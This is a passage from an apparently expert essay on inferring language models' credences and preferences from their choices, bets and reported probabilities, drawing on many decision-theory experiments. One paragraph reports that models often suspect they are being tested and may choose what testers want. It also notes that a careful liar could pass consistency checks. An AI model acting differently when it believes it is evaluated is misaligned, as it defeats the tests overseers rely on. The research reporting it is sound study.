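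The reasons the models gave point mostly to utility. In the examples Payne prints, they repeat the stated odds without disputing them, but add consequences that are not part of the gamble. In the naval crisis, o3 calculated that all three options had the same expected territory, then chose based on casualties, sanctions and allies' reactions. It did this twice with the same figures and reached different decisions. GPT-4o, 15 points behind with two minutes to play, argued that half a point would not change the result and that only the riskiest plan might start a comeback.

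That is a sensible reason to gamble if only winning matters. It also means the two versions of a story did not describe the same prizes, since half a point is worth more in a tied game than in one that is almost certainly lost. Payne's game starts from two different scores, unlike classic framing experiments, which describe the same outcome in two ways. The reasons a model writes may not have caused its choice, and the stories could also have shifted the model's credences about unmentioned consequences, such as the chance of a wider war.

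In one comparison, Payne kept the situation constant but translated the border dispute into French. The models chose the riskiest option in 12 of 245 decisions in French and in none of 240 in English. The numbers are small, but the stated odds and prizes were the same, so this difference must come from what the models associate with the words.

Payne also removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 the gambles in mathematical notation. The models called the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers. When required to choose one, they always took the certain half point. Payne interprets this as risk aversion that the models added themselves. In at least one explanation, o3 did call the risk-free option the natural tie-breaker. But that option was also listed first, and the experiment did not vary the order.

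We can't tell from the mathematical prompt whether the stories had changed credences or utilities, because it fixed both by giving the odds and defining the value of an outcome as the number of points gained. To separate the two, a researcher could keep the story but let two coin tosses decide the result. In Payne's stories, the 25% is the chance that a plan will succeed, and a model that knows about naval operations may have its own opinion of that chance, but it has no such opinion about two coins both landing heads. If the models still chose the same way when the coins determined whether the country gained the territory, the story must have affected their utilities. If the effect disappeared, they had probably doubted the stated chance of success.

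### Does the model take the offer as real?

Even a model that accepts the stated odds may doubt that its answer will have any effect. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. As Mazeika and colleagues had done, they first fitted utilities to models' forced choices, using seven models and outcomes that included policies and saving various numbers of people or animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the stated preferences were very consistent.

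The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A panel of other models compared pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
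|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the writing, but the plea improved it, so the models were capable of better work and the judges could recognize it. Neither larger differences in utility nor the prospect of saving 1,000 lives improved the writing, and letting the models reason first did not help on the essays. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choices between outcomes do not reveal desires that motivate a model, and that alarming preferences found this way are not necessarily dangerous.

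None of their checks varied how believable the sponsor's offer was. Disbelief could produce the same pattern, because it affects effort differently from choice. As in a standard gamble, doubt about the whole scenario does not change which option a model picks in a forced choice. But if c is the model's credence that the sponsor will keep the promise, extra work is worthwhile only if

c·g·u > k

where u is the value of the outcome, g is how much the extra work raises the chance of winning, and k is whatever counts against doing it. If u is 1, g is 0.1 and k is 0.02, then c must exceed 20%. A model with a credence of 5% in the sponsor's promise would state its preferences with perfect consistency and never work harder for them.

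Two results are hard to explain by disbelief alone. First, the writing did not improve at all as the utilities rose, although at a credence of 5%, an outcome five times as valuable would have made the extra work worthwhile. The disbelief would have to be almost total. Second, the models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. A model that expected nothing to happen would have no reason to hold back. The models may have learned in training to react badly to harmful text, without any belief about the sponsor, but Zhou and Ackerman's reading still seems more likely than pure disbelief.

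Their result concerns effort, though, and a preference may still guide what a model chooses to do. They cite earlier work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An agent's decision about which of two projects to fund is much more like the forced choice than the essay contest.

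Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one test. A model that suspects a test doubts the whole scenario, not just the gamble, because in a test neither the certain outcome nor the lottery will take place. This doubt therefore doesn't change the switching point of a standard gamble, as long as the model still picks what it would want if the choice were real.

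A model that suspects a test may instead pick what it thinks the testers want. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's analysis of what happens inside Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a possible test appeared to shape a concrete choice, though Anthropic said little about how the model's behavior changed. If a model funds the flood barrier because it expects testers to approve of caution, the stated probability at which it switches depends on both what it believes about the testers and how bad it thinks a flood would be.

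## Does adding a probability to the prompt change the preferences recovered?

If a stated probability changes only what a model believes, the model's choices should imply the same preferences whether or not the prompt contains the number. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this with medical diagnoses. Models chose much more consistently when the prompt gave a probability, but they also chose as if their preferences had changed. This happened even when the number was the model's own earlier estimate.

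### The experiment

In each of four tasks, the researchers gave models short patient descriptions and asked about one condition: structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, or colic in crying infants. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama-4 Scout.

The first question in each decision prompt was whether the model could decide if the patient was likely to have the condition, and the second was what it would decide if it had to. The researchers counted a "No" to the first question as deferring. Otherwise, they counted the second answer as diagnosing the condition or ruling it out. In a separate conversation, they asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition, and used this elicited belief as a stand-in for the credence behind the decision.

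The baseline prompt contained only the description and the questions. Other versions added one of the following:

- the model's own elicited belief
- a reference probability, based on large sets of patient records for heart disease and diabetes, and on statistical models built by clinicians for the two children's conditions
- a cost function, which assigned a number to each kind of error and to deferring.

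Both probability prompts introduced the probability with the words "has been estimated to be" and named no source, so a model could not tell when the figure was its own. This wording is closer to testimony than to an instruction to assume the number.

### From decisions to cost ratios

Yamin and colleagues assumed that a correct decision costs nothing, and that every other result has a fixed cost:

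ℓ = c_FP if the model diagnoses a healthy patient (a false positive)

ℓ = c_FN if it rules out the condition in an ill patient (a false negative)

ℓ = c_D if it defers, whether the patient is ill or not

For a patient who is ill with probability p, the expected costs are then

L(diagnose) = (1 − p)·c_FP

L(rule out) = p·c_FN

L(defer) = c_D

The model may not always choose the cheapest option, so the researchers used a three-option version of the usual formula for noisy choice. The probability of choosing option a is

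P(a) = e^(−L(a)/β) / [e^(−L(diagnose)/β) + e^(−L(rule out)/β) + e^(−L(defer)/β)]

where β measures the noise. They then looked for the costs that made the model's actual decisions most probable.

We can recover only the ratios between these costs from choices, because doubling all three costs and β leaves every fraction L(a)/β, and so every choice probability, unchanged. The researchers therefore set β to 1 and reported two implied cost ratios, c_FN/c_FP and c_D/c_FP. If c_FN/c_FP is 5, the model acts as if missing a disease were five times as bad as a false alarm.

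A model can thus become more consistent without its preferences changing. Suppose the costs are 1 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring, and the patient has a 30% chance of being ill. The model then defers 46% of the time, diagnoses 37% of the time and rules out the condition 17% of the time. If all three costs are four times as large, these figures become 68%, 31% and 1%, even though the cost ratios are the same. More consistent choices are compatible with Anscombe and Aumann's separation of belief from preference, but a change in the cost ratios would be a problem for it.

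### One patient, three sets of preferences

The cost ratios also depend on the probability that the researcher assumes. Suppose a model considers the same patient, a 67-year-old woman with a slightly abnormal heart tracing, 300 times. It diagnoses heart disease 100 times, rules it out 100 times and defers 100 times. By the choice formula, all three options must have the same expected cost:

(1 − p)·c_FP = p·c_FN = c_D

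Dividing by c_FP gives c_FN/c_FP = (1 − p)/p and c_D/c_FP = 1 − p.

| Probability of disease the researcher assumes | Cost of a missed disease, in false alarms | Cost of deferring, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The same 300 answers could come from a model that weights a missed disease much more heavily than a false alarm, or from one that weights it only slightly more. The insurer had the same problem with Ada and Ben. Yamin and colleagues try to solve it by asking the model for p, so the accuracy of their baseline cost ratios depends on the accuracy of its answer.

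### Results with a probability in the prompt

The researchers measured consistency by how often a model chose the option with the lowest expected cost, given the model's implied cost ratios and the relevant probability.

| Model | Description only | With reference probability | With own estimate | With cost function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 74.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 82.2% | 89.8% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
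| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 98.8% | 94.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 61.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 76.7% |

Either kind of probability made every model more consistent overall. The main exception was GPT-5 Minimal on the diabetes cases, where it scored 98.6% with the description alone, 83.0% with the reference probability and 72.0% with its own estimate. It may have scored so high without a probability because it gave almost every patient the same answer. A model that always defers gets a perfect score if we assume that deferring has no penalty, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model weighs consequences carefully.

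The implied cost ratios also changed substantially. When the prompt contained only a description, some models deferred so often that their implied cost of deferring was close to zero. When it included a probability, the models made more diagnoses or ruled out more conditions, as if deferring had become more costly relative to an error.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether assuming fixed preferences would predict the effect of adding the reference probability to the prompt. For several sets of benchmark costs, they totaled the cost of each model's decisions given the patients' true conditions. For example, if the total fell from 80 to 60 when the prompt included the probability, the actual reduction was 25%. To predict the reduction, they simulated an agent that had the model's baseline cost ratios and always chose the option with the lowest expected cost, first using the elicited beliefs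 and then the reference probabilities.

The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of −0.26, so the actual benefit tended to be slightly smaller where the simulation predicted a larger one. Frequent deferral helps explain why the simulation predicted poorly. If a model's implied cost of deferring is near zero, the simulated agent keeps deferring whatever probability it receives, while the real model starts to make decisions. The negative sign is weak evidence because the researchers scored the same decisions under several sets of benchmark costs, so the scores are not independent.

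When the simulation could also use the cost ratios implied by the model's new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. This shows that the decisions made with a probability in the prompt fit a fairly stable set of preferences, which differs from the set implied by the baseline decisions. The simulation is not a true forecast, because the researchers had to see the decisions before fitting the new ratios.

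### Results with costs in the prompt

Prompts that stated a cost function came closer to changing only the models' costs. A simulation that replaced the models' implied costs with the stated ones, and left their beliefs alone, predicted reductions that correlated at 0.56 with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.91 when the simulation used the cost ratios that the models actually adopted. The fair comparison between the two kinds of prompt is 0.56 against −0.26, because neither prediction used the decisions it was tested against.

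The models didn't always adopt the costs they were given. Their implied cost ratios usually moved toward the stated ones, but often stopped short or went too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 High and 25% for GPT-5 Minimal. Asking the models about their preferences was also unreliable. When the researchers asked for general cost ratios, the answers matched only 24% to 58% of the models' decisions.

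Newer models follow stated costs more closely. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to emergency triage, but with a yes-or-no choice instead of three options. It tested 18 combinations of model and reasoning level. The stated cost of a missed emergency ranged from one hundredth to 100 times that of an unnecessary referral. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned first followed the stated ratios closely over most of this range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not as far, and the smallest models hardly moved without reasoning. None of the prompts gave the patient's probability of needing emergency care, so the study doesn't test whether a stated probability changes preferences.

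### Why would a model's own estimate change its choices?

Partial belief in the stated probability cannot explain why stating a model's own estimate in the prompt changes its cost ratios. If the stated probability equals the model's prior, averaging the two with any weights gives the same number, so the model should act on the same credence as before. New information about the patient therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the estimate differs from the credence the model was acting on.

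A number might instead lead the model to calculate. For example, it could follow a simple rule and diagnose every patient whose probability is above 50%. This would imply that the two kinds of error are equally bad and that deferring is at least half as bad as an error, and the model's decisions would fit those preferences perfectly. GPT-5 High may have used a rule of this kind, since its decisions were 100% consistent in all four tasks when the prompt included its own estimate.

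But a number does not always have this effect. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 made two-way choices with stated costs, with and without its own reported probability in the prompt. With medium reasoning, its choices agreed with that probability 98.4% of the time when the prompt left it out and 99.8% when the prompt included it. Without reasoning, agreement had much more room to improve but rose only from 87.0% to 89.9%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was very high, and that telling them to use their own confidence to decide made little difference.

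The option to defer may matter more than any calculation. The question "Can you make a decision?" is about the model's ability to decide, so the model might answer "No" because the description contains too little information. If the prompt then gives a 20% chance of disease, the model can easily conclude that the patient is unlikely to be ill. It will stop deferring, although the harm it assigns to a delayed diagnosis may not have changed. This would happen whether the prompt gives the model's own estimate or the reference probability, and it is consistent with the observed rise in the implied cost of deferring.

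The cost function could also misrepresent deferral. It assigns the same cost to deferring for every patient, but the value of waiting for more tests depends on what they might reveal. A doctor who arrives at 20% from three facts about a patient has good reason to order tests. If the 20% seems to come from someone who has already assessed the case, there may be less left to learn. A doctor with the same values in both cases could therefore defer in the first and decide in the second. The method would record this as a change in preferences because it can't represent the difference any other way.

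The harm from an error may also vary. Missing heart disease, for example, could be worse in a patient of 40 than in one of 90. If a model's choices reflect this difference when the prompt gives only a description, but depend mainly on the probability when the prompt states one, adding the probability will make the model seem more consistent and also seem to have different preferences.

### Could the baseline beliefs be wrong?

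The apparent change in preferences might also come from mismeasuring the model's beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a loss of 1 to either kind of error and 0.3 to deferring. It acts on a 35% chance that a patient is ill but reports 10% when asked. Given only the description, it defers, because ruling out the disease has an expected loss of 0.35. A researcher who trusts the reported 10% calculates that loss as 0.1 and infers that the loss from deferring is even lower. If the next prompt states the 10% and the model adopts it, the model will rule out the disease. The researcher will then infer that the loss from deferring is above 0.1, even though the model's preferences haven't changed.

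To test how sensitive their estimates were to errors in the elicited beliefs, Yamin and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The baseline cost ratios typically changed by no more than 2.5%. This is a mild test, because a model's repeated answers to the same question varied by about 9 to 11 points. But averaging five answers instead of using one changed the ratios by less than 2%, so ordinary inconsistency in the answers is an unlikely explanation.

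These checks don't cover errors that go in the same direction for most patients, like the one in the example. If a model regularly reports more extreme probabilities than it acts on, averaging its answers will not help. On the same four tasks, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that decisions contained information about patients' conditions that the reported probabilities left out, although this gap was small for the strongest models. Faulty reports may therefore account for part of the change in cost ratios, especially for Llama, which had the largest gap.

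Yamin and colleagues conclude that a stated probability changes both a model's information and the preferences that guide its choices. Their results show that the two sets of decisions, combined with the reported beliefs, don't fit a single set of costs. But the main cause seems more likely to be a change in how the models interpreted deferral than a change in how heavily they weighted missed diseases or false alarms.

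### How far the result extends

The experiment covered only three models, one of them at two reasoning levels, and all three are now old. All four tasks were medical and used the same question about whether the model could decide. There still seems to be no replication of the probability result with other models or other kinds of decision. The experiment also didn't include prompts that stated both a probability and a cost function. Those would have shown whether the effect disappears when the model doesn't have to supply its own costs. Sun and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this, and the small effect they found suggests that the effect might disappear.

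Other studies confirm that the probabilities and payoffs in a decision problem can influence each other. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), adding payoffs to a prompt changed the probabilities that six small models reported, even though the evidence was the same. When the models answered without reasoning, the typical change was 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation. Training them to keep their original estimates reduced the change to 2 to 12 points. Larger models may be less affected. When the May experiment added a cost function to the question about probability, GPT-5 High's answers differed from its usual ones by 11 points, while its repeated answers to the usual question differed by 9 points.

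A stated probability can change a model's reported beliefs, as Anscombe and Aumann's method requires. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) kept the evidence about intensive-care patients fixed and varied a supplied estimate of their risk of needing a ventilator from 10% to 90%. The models' own estimates tended to rise with the supplied one, and in 70.4% of cases they never fell as it increased. But the stated probability may also change how a model understands its options, which would be a problem for the method.

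A better experiment would give deferral a definite meaning. Deferring could mean ordering a diagnostic test that always reveals the patient's condition and costs a fixed amount, so that its value would not depend on where the probability came from. Researchers could then add the model's own estimate to the prompt, labeled as its own. If the implied cost ratios stayed the same, the meaning of deferral probably caused the change that Yamin and colleagues observed. If the ratios still changed, faulty belief reports or a real change in preferences would be more likely explanations.

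## Can a model's beliefs be read from its bets once the payoffs are fixed?

Once the payoffs are fixed, the beliefs of the most capable models can largely be read from their bets. Their bets on a case agree well with their other answers about it, so a single credence predicts both. Weaker models often demand better odds than their own forecasts justify, and their forecasts can change when the prompt mentions what is at stake.

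In the second step of Anscombe and Aumann's method, the observer matched Clara's bet on Merlin to a spin for the same two prizes, so her utilities canceled. A researcher who does this in a prompt has to state the chance on the wheel, and then depends on the model adopting it. Most studies of models' bets fix the payoffs instead. Suppose a bet gains r points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. A model that cares only about the average number of points, and has a credence of p in the event, should accept when

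p·r > 1 − p, so p > 1/(r + 1)

If it accepts when the gain is 9 points but declines when the gain is 4, its credence is between 10% and 20%.

But these payoffs are also just numbers in a prompt, and the model may not adopt them. Suppose its credence that a patient has kidney disease is 15%, and the stated payoffs make missing the disease twice as bad as an unnecessary test. Under those payoffs, the model should test only patients whose probability of disease is above one third. If it instead considers a missed disease nine times as bad, its threshold is 10% and it will test this patient. A researcher who assumes the model adopted the stated payoffs will wrongly conclude that its credence is above one third, mistaking a difference in values for a difference in belief. Even if the model does adopt the payoffs, inferring its credence this way also requires that it value a point equally whether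 or not the patient is ill.

### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's experiment can detect this problem because its 16 questions about each case pose the same choice in several ways. The experiment used 500 cases from each of three domains, one of which was kidney screening. In three of the questions, Smolin and Wilder asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In another, they asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

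The other twelve questions formed four matched sets. The prompts in one set contained an instruction to screen anyone with at least a 10% probability of disease, a statement that a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or a bet that gains nine points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. All three imply a threshold of 10%. The other sets implied thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

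Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden belief z, which accounts for everything the 16 answers have in common. For a yes-or-no question, they assumed

log(P(yes)/P(no)) = α + β·log(z/(1 − z))

where β is positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The values of α and β depend on the question but not on the case. If α is 4.4 and β is 2, for example, the model says "yes" half the time when z is 10%, 84% of the time when z is 20%, and 18% of the time when z is 5%. Its actual threshold for this question is therefore 10%, which the researchers could compare with the threshold in the prompt.

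They also assumed that the number the model reports equals z on average. This departs from Anscombe and Aumann, because the scale of the beliefs then comes from the model's reports rather than its bets. Without that assumption, the researchers would have had to trust the stated payoffs to tell whether a patient's probability of being ill is 15% or 25%. Otherwise, the answers could show only that one patient seems more likely to be ill than another.

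Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, this one number accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Giving each case a second hidden number hardly improved the predictions. The predictions for these models also remained accurate when the researchers left one of the three question formats, such as the bets, out of the curve fitting and then predicted the answers in that format.

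For the best models, the reported probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. This offers some support for the clinical cost-ratio study, which relied on such reports, but it mainly shows that the reports rank cases correctly. Reports that were always higher than the credence behind the model's bets could predict just as well, because each question has its own fitted threshold.

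The fitted thresholds show whether models follow the stated payoffs. Of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder plot them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and it made little difference whether the prompt gave a threshold, costs or a bet. Qwen3 32B was further off, and the small Gemma 3 4B further still. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when acting meant placing a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. Whatever the cause, a researcher who assumed that such a model's bets followed the stated payoffs would underestimate its credences.

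Decisions, like reported probabilities, depended partly on the reasoning that came before them. Reports predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case, so a credence inferred from a bet may not hold in another conversation.

### Tests that leave the utilities open

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's reported beliefs fit its decisions, without assuming particular payoffs. They used the same tasks, models and three possible decisions (diagnose, rule out or defer) as the clinical cost-ratio study. They assumed only that a model tends to choose actions with higher expected utility, and that utility depends on the action and whether the patient is ill.

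One consequence is that a decision should carry no information about the patient's condition beyond what the belief already contains:

P(action | belief, ill) = P(action | belief, not ill)

If two patients have the same probability of disease, each action has the same expected utility for both, so the model should choose it equally often. Any remaining difference in its decisions is noise, unrelated to who is ill. Suppose a model reports 30% for each of 100 patients, diagnoses 50 of them and rules out the disease in the rest. If 25 of the 50 it diagnosed are ill but only 5 of the other 50 are, the model used information in its decisions that its reported probabilities did not reflect.

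The other consequence is that decisions should move with belief. If the probability of disease is p, the expected utility of an action a is

u(a, not ill) + p·d(a), where d(a) = u(a, ill) − u(a, not ill)

A rise in p therefore most helps the actions with the highest d. For example, d might be 0 for ruling out the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. A model that rules out the disease in 60% of patients, defers on 30% and diagnoses 10% then has an average d of 0.25. This average should not be lower at a higher p than at a lower one. If it were, the model could raise its total expected utility by swapping its mixes of choices at the two probabilities, without changing how randomly it chooses overall. Since the researchers did not know d, they looked for any values of d that would make the average rise with belief.

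They applied both tests to 200 patients in each of the four tasks. The second column below shows how much adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the squared error in predicting who was ill.

| Model | Error reduction from knowing the decision | Tasks in which choices clearly moved with belief | Change in reports when the prompt stated a scoring rule | Ordinary variation in reports |
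|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 4.9% | 2 of 4 | 7.0 points | 8.9 points |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 6.2% | 2 of 4 | 10.8 points | 11.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 | 9.5 points | 9.1 points |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 | 21.8 points | 9.7 points |

A sensitive statistical test found some extra information in every model's decisions on every task. Only Llama's decisions on fever clearly moved the wrong way. The other cases were inconclusive, often because the choices hardly moved.

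The last two columns concern what Yamin and colleagues call prize independence, which they trace to Anscombe and Aumann. Under this principle, an agent should have the same belief about an event regardless of what the agent stands to gain. When the prompt added that squared error would determine the model's score, three of the models changed their reports no more than they did between repetitions. Llama changed its reports more than twice as much.

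Passing these tests proves less than failing them. An agent that reports and chooses at random passes the first, and a careful liar could pass both. A pass shows only that some roughly rational agent with the reported beliefs could have made the same choices. A failure could reflect either a hidden belief or a preference. If a model considers a missed disease worse in younger patients, its decisions will depend directly on age, and age may predict illness better than the model's report does. No observation could distinguish this preference from a hidden belief, and Yamin and colleagues choose to count it as belief.

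Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a test that uses payoffs in money but doesn't assume that a model values every dollar equally. It relies on a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. Suppose a model divides a budget between claims that pay a dollar if it rains and claims that pay a dollar if it stays dry. Assume that each extra dollar is worth no more than the last, and that money has the same value in both weathers. For the best portfolio, the last cent spent on either claim must bring the same expected utility. A model whose credence in rain is p will therefore buy more rain claims than dry claims only if

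(price of a rain claim)/(price of a dry claim) ≤ p/(1 − p)

If the model buys more rain claims than dry claims when the two prices are equal, and more dry claims than rain claims when rain claims cost twice as much, its credence in rain is between ½ and ⅔, whatever the exact shape of its utility curve. If it did the opposite in both cases, no credence would be consistent with its purchases. The full theorem extends this comparison to any number of states and purchases. The model must still prefer more dollars to fewer, but its utility need not be proportional to the dollar amount.

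Inferred credences must also be consistent with one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured how much a bettor could be sure of winning from a model with inconsistent forecasts. If a model puts rain at 30% and dry weather at 60%, a bettor can buy a $1 bet on each from it for 90 cents in total and always collect a dollar. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B made 14 related forecasts about a stock on each of 100 occasions. The sure profit was at least 0.1% of the total stake on 48 occasions, but at least 1% on only 6.

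### When the stakes move the belief

Anscombe and Aumann's theorem assigns one credence to each event, whatever prizes depend on it. If a model's credence changes with the stakes, bets with different stakes can measure different credences. Suppose a model's credence in an equipment failure is 15% when the prompt mentions no stakes. When the prompt adds that a missed failure costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 20%, so at 15% the model should do nothing. But mentioning the cost raises its credence to 25%, and it orders a repair. A researcher who relies on this choice will infer a credence above 20%. A researcher who knows the model's original credence was 15% will instead infer that it considers a missed failure at least 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm (0.85/0.15). Both inferences are wrong about the model before the prompt mentioned the cost.

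In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues measured such shifts in six small models, using 200 cases from 20 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. They first gave a model only the evidence, asked for a probability five times and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence and a decision, and asked for both a probability and a choice. They varied the penalties for the two kinds of error, which implied thresholds from 9% to 91%, and described each decision in eight ways, including as an insurance purchase, a trade and a bet.

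Let D be the average absolute difference between the probability reported with the decision and the earlier average. D would be above zero even for a model with perfectly stable beliefs, because its answers vary randomly. The researchers estimated this random part, F, by repeating the same prompts. Since independent variations add up as squares, they defined the excess shift as

√(D² − F²), or zero if D is less than F

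If D is 20 percentage points and F is 8, the excess is about 18 points. The excess ranged from 16 to 24 points for direct answers, and from 10 to 27 points when the models reasoned first or saw a worked example. The measure ignores direction, so it does not show whether higher stakes made the models' answers more optimistic or more pessimistic.

The models also misapplied the stated costs. When they answered directly, a quarter to a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had given in the same response, so their bets would be a poor guide even to the beliefs they reported. When they reasoned first, three of the larger models (Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 4B and 9B) made such errors only 5% to 8% of the time.

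Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on their original probabilities, paired with the choices that those probabilities and the stated costs implied. For the models trained to answer directly, the remaining excess (2 to 12 points) was two to three times as large in subjects left out of the training as in familiar ones, while new descriptions of the decision added at most 2 points. The choices were about as good in new subjects, but 16% to 43% of them still contradicted the reported probability when the training had left out a whole class of descriptions. Such training could make a model's beliefs easier to read from its bets, but it would make the model's own values harder to read, since the model learns to apply whatever costs the prompt states.

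A model's reported probability can change without a change in its belief. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) tested small vision-language models that read a position from a scale and advised someone else about it. A payoff stated in the prompt could change what a model reported. The evidence that the model wasn't just misreading the scale comes mainly from one model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B. When a payoff changes the report but not the belief, the bet might be better evidence of the belief than the report is.

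### Utilities from self-reported chances of success

Researchers can also reverse the inference and use reported beliefs to measure how much a model values money. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it failed. Before each decision, each model estimated its chance of success and could see the results of its earlier contracts.

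For each level of accumulated profit w, the researchers found the estimated chance of success t above which the model usually accepted. At that threshold, it should be indifferent:

t·u(w + 1) + (1 − t)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose the threshold is 60% when the model has earned nothing, and set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Then 0.6·u(1) + 0.4·u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −1.5. Losing a dollar is therefore one and a half times as bad as gaining one is good. If the threshold is also 60% after a profit of $1, then 0.6·u(2) = 1, so u(2) ≈ 1.67 and the second dollar is worth two thirds as much as the first. Repeating this step at other levels of profit gives the whole curve.

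All the models appeared risk averse, and a threshold correctly predicted most of their decisions. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given their own estimates, although every model overestimated its chances. They also cite the fact that utility always rose with profit. But we can rewrite the equation as

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − t)/t)·[u(w) − u(w − 1)]

If one dollar has positive value, the calculation gives every other dollar positive value too, for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. The rising curves therefore result from the calculation, and only the consistency of the thresholds is evidence of rationality.

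The apparent risk aversion depends on the models reporting their actual credences. Suppose a model values all dollars equally and accepts whenever its credence in success is above 50%, but reports 70% when its credence is 50%. The researchers would record a threshold of 70% and conclude that losing a dollar is 2.3 times as bad for it as gaining one is good. After repeated failures, many of the larger models accepted far fewer contracts but lowered their estimates only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, which could turn a small drop in confidence into many refusals. But the models' actual credences may also have fallen further than the reported ones, and Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that reports may differ from a model's "true confidence".

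A roulette lottery could help separate these explanations. If the model also turned down a spin with a 60% chance of winning a dollar and a 40% chance of losing one, it would probably be risk averse. If it accepted the spin but refused contracts it gave a 60% chance of completing successfully, its estimates of its own success would be too high.

### Betting against one's own forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave models $100 to bet and told them which utility function to maximize. In a preliminary test, the models bet on a fair coin when the market put the probability of heads at 25%. A model told to maximize its expected winnings should bet all $100 on heads, but one told to maximize expected logarithmic utility should bet only a third of it. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models bet exactly these amounts. Because the same credence of 50%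 led to different stakes, an observer needs to know the utility function to calculate a credence from the size of a bet.

A stake can still show roughly how confident a model is. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot study with fictional money, models were correct about 99% of the time when they bet at least 40,000 coins, and much less often when they bet very little.

Pal and colleagues then asked seven models to forecast real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and separately had them bet at the market's odds. Each model bet on the side its forecast favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in more than half of cases. The models apparently saw the market's probability only when they bet, so they may have revised their forecasts then. But averaging a forecast with the market's probability can't explain a bet on the wrong side.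 If the forecast is 60% and the market is at 80%, any average of the two is below 80%, so the model should bet against the event.

The models may instead have bet on whichever outcome they gave the higher probability. At 60%, the event is more likely than not, so a model that ignores the price will bet on it. The coin toss could not reveal this mistake, because heads and tails are equally likely. Random error is a less plausible explanation, since the models usually chose the same side under both utility functions.

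Other models ignored the payoffs almost completely. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang and colleagues gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. Since the models almost never declined, an observer who trusted the stated penalty would infer that they were nearly certain. Yet on a very hard exam, with penalties of 10 or more, their average reported confidence ranged from 51% to 94%. Their reported confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, as Anscombe and Aumann's method requires of beliefs. But the models failed to adopt the stated payoffs, perhaps because their training had strongly favored giving an answer.

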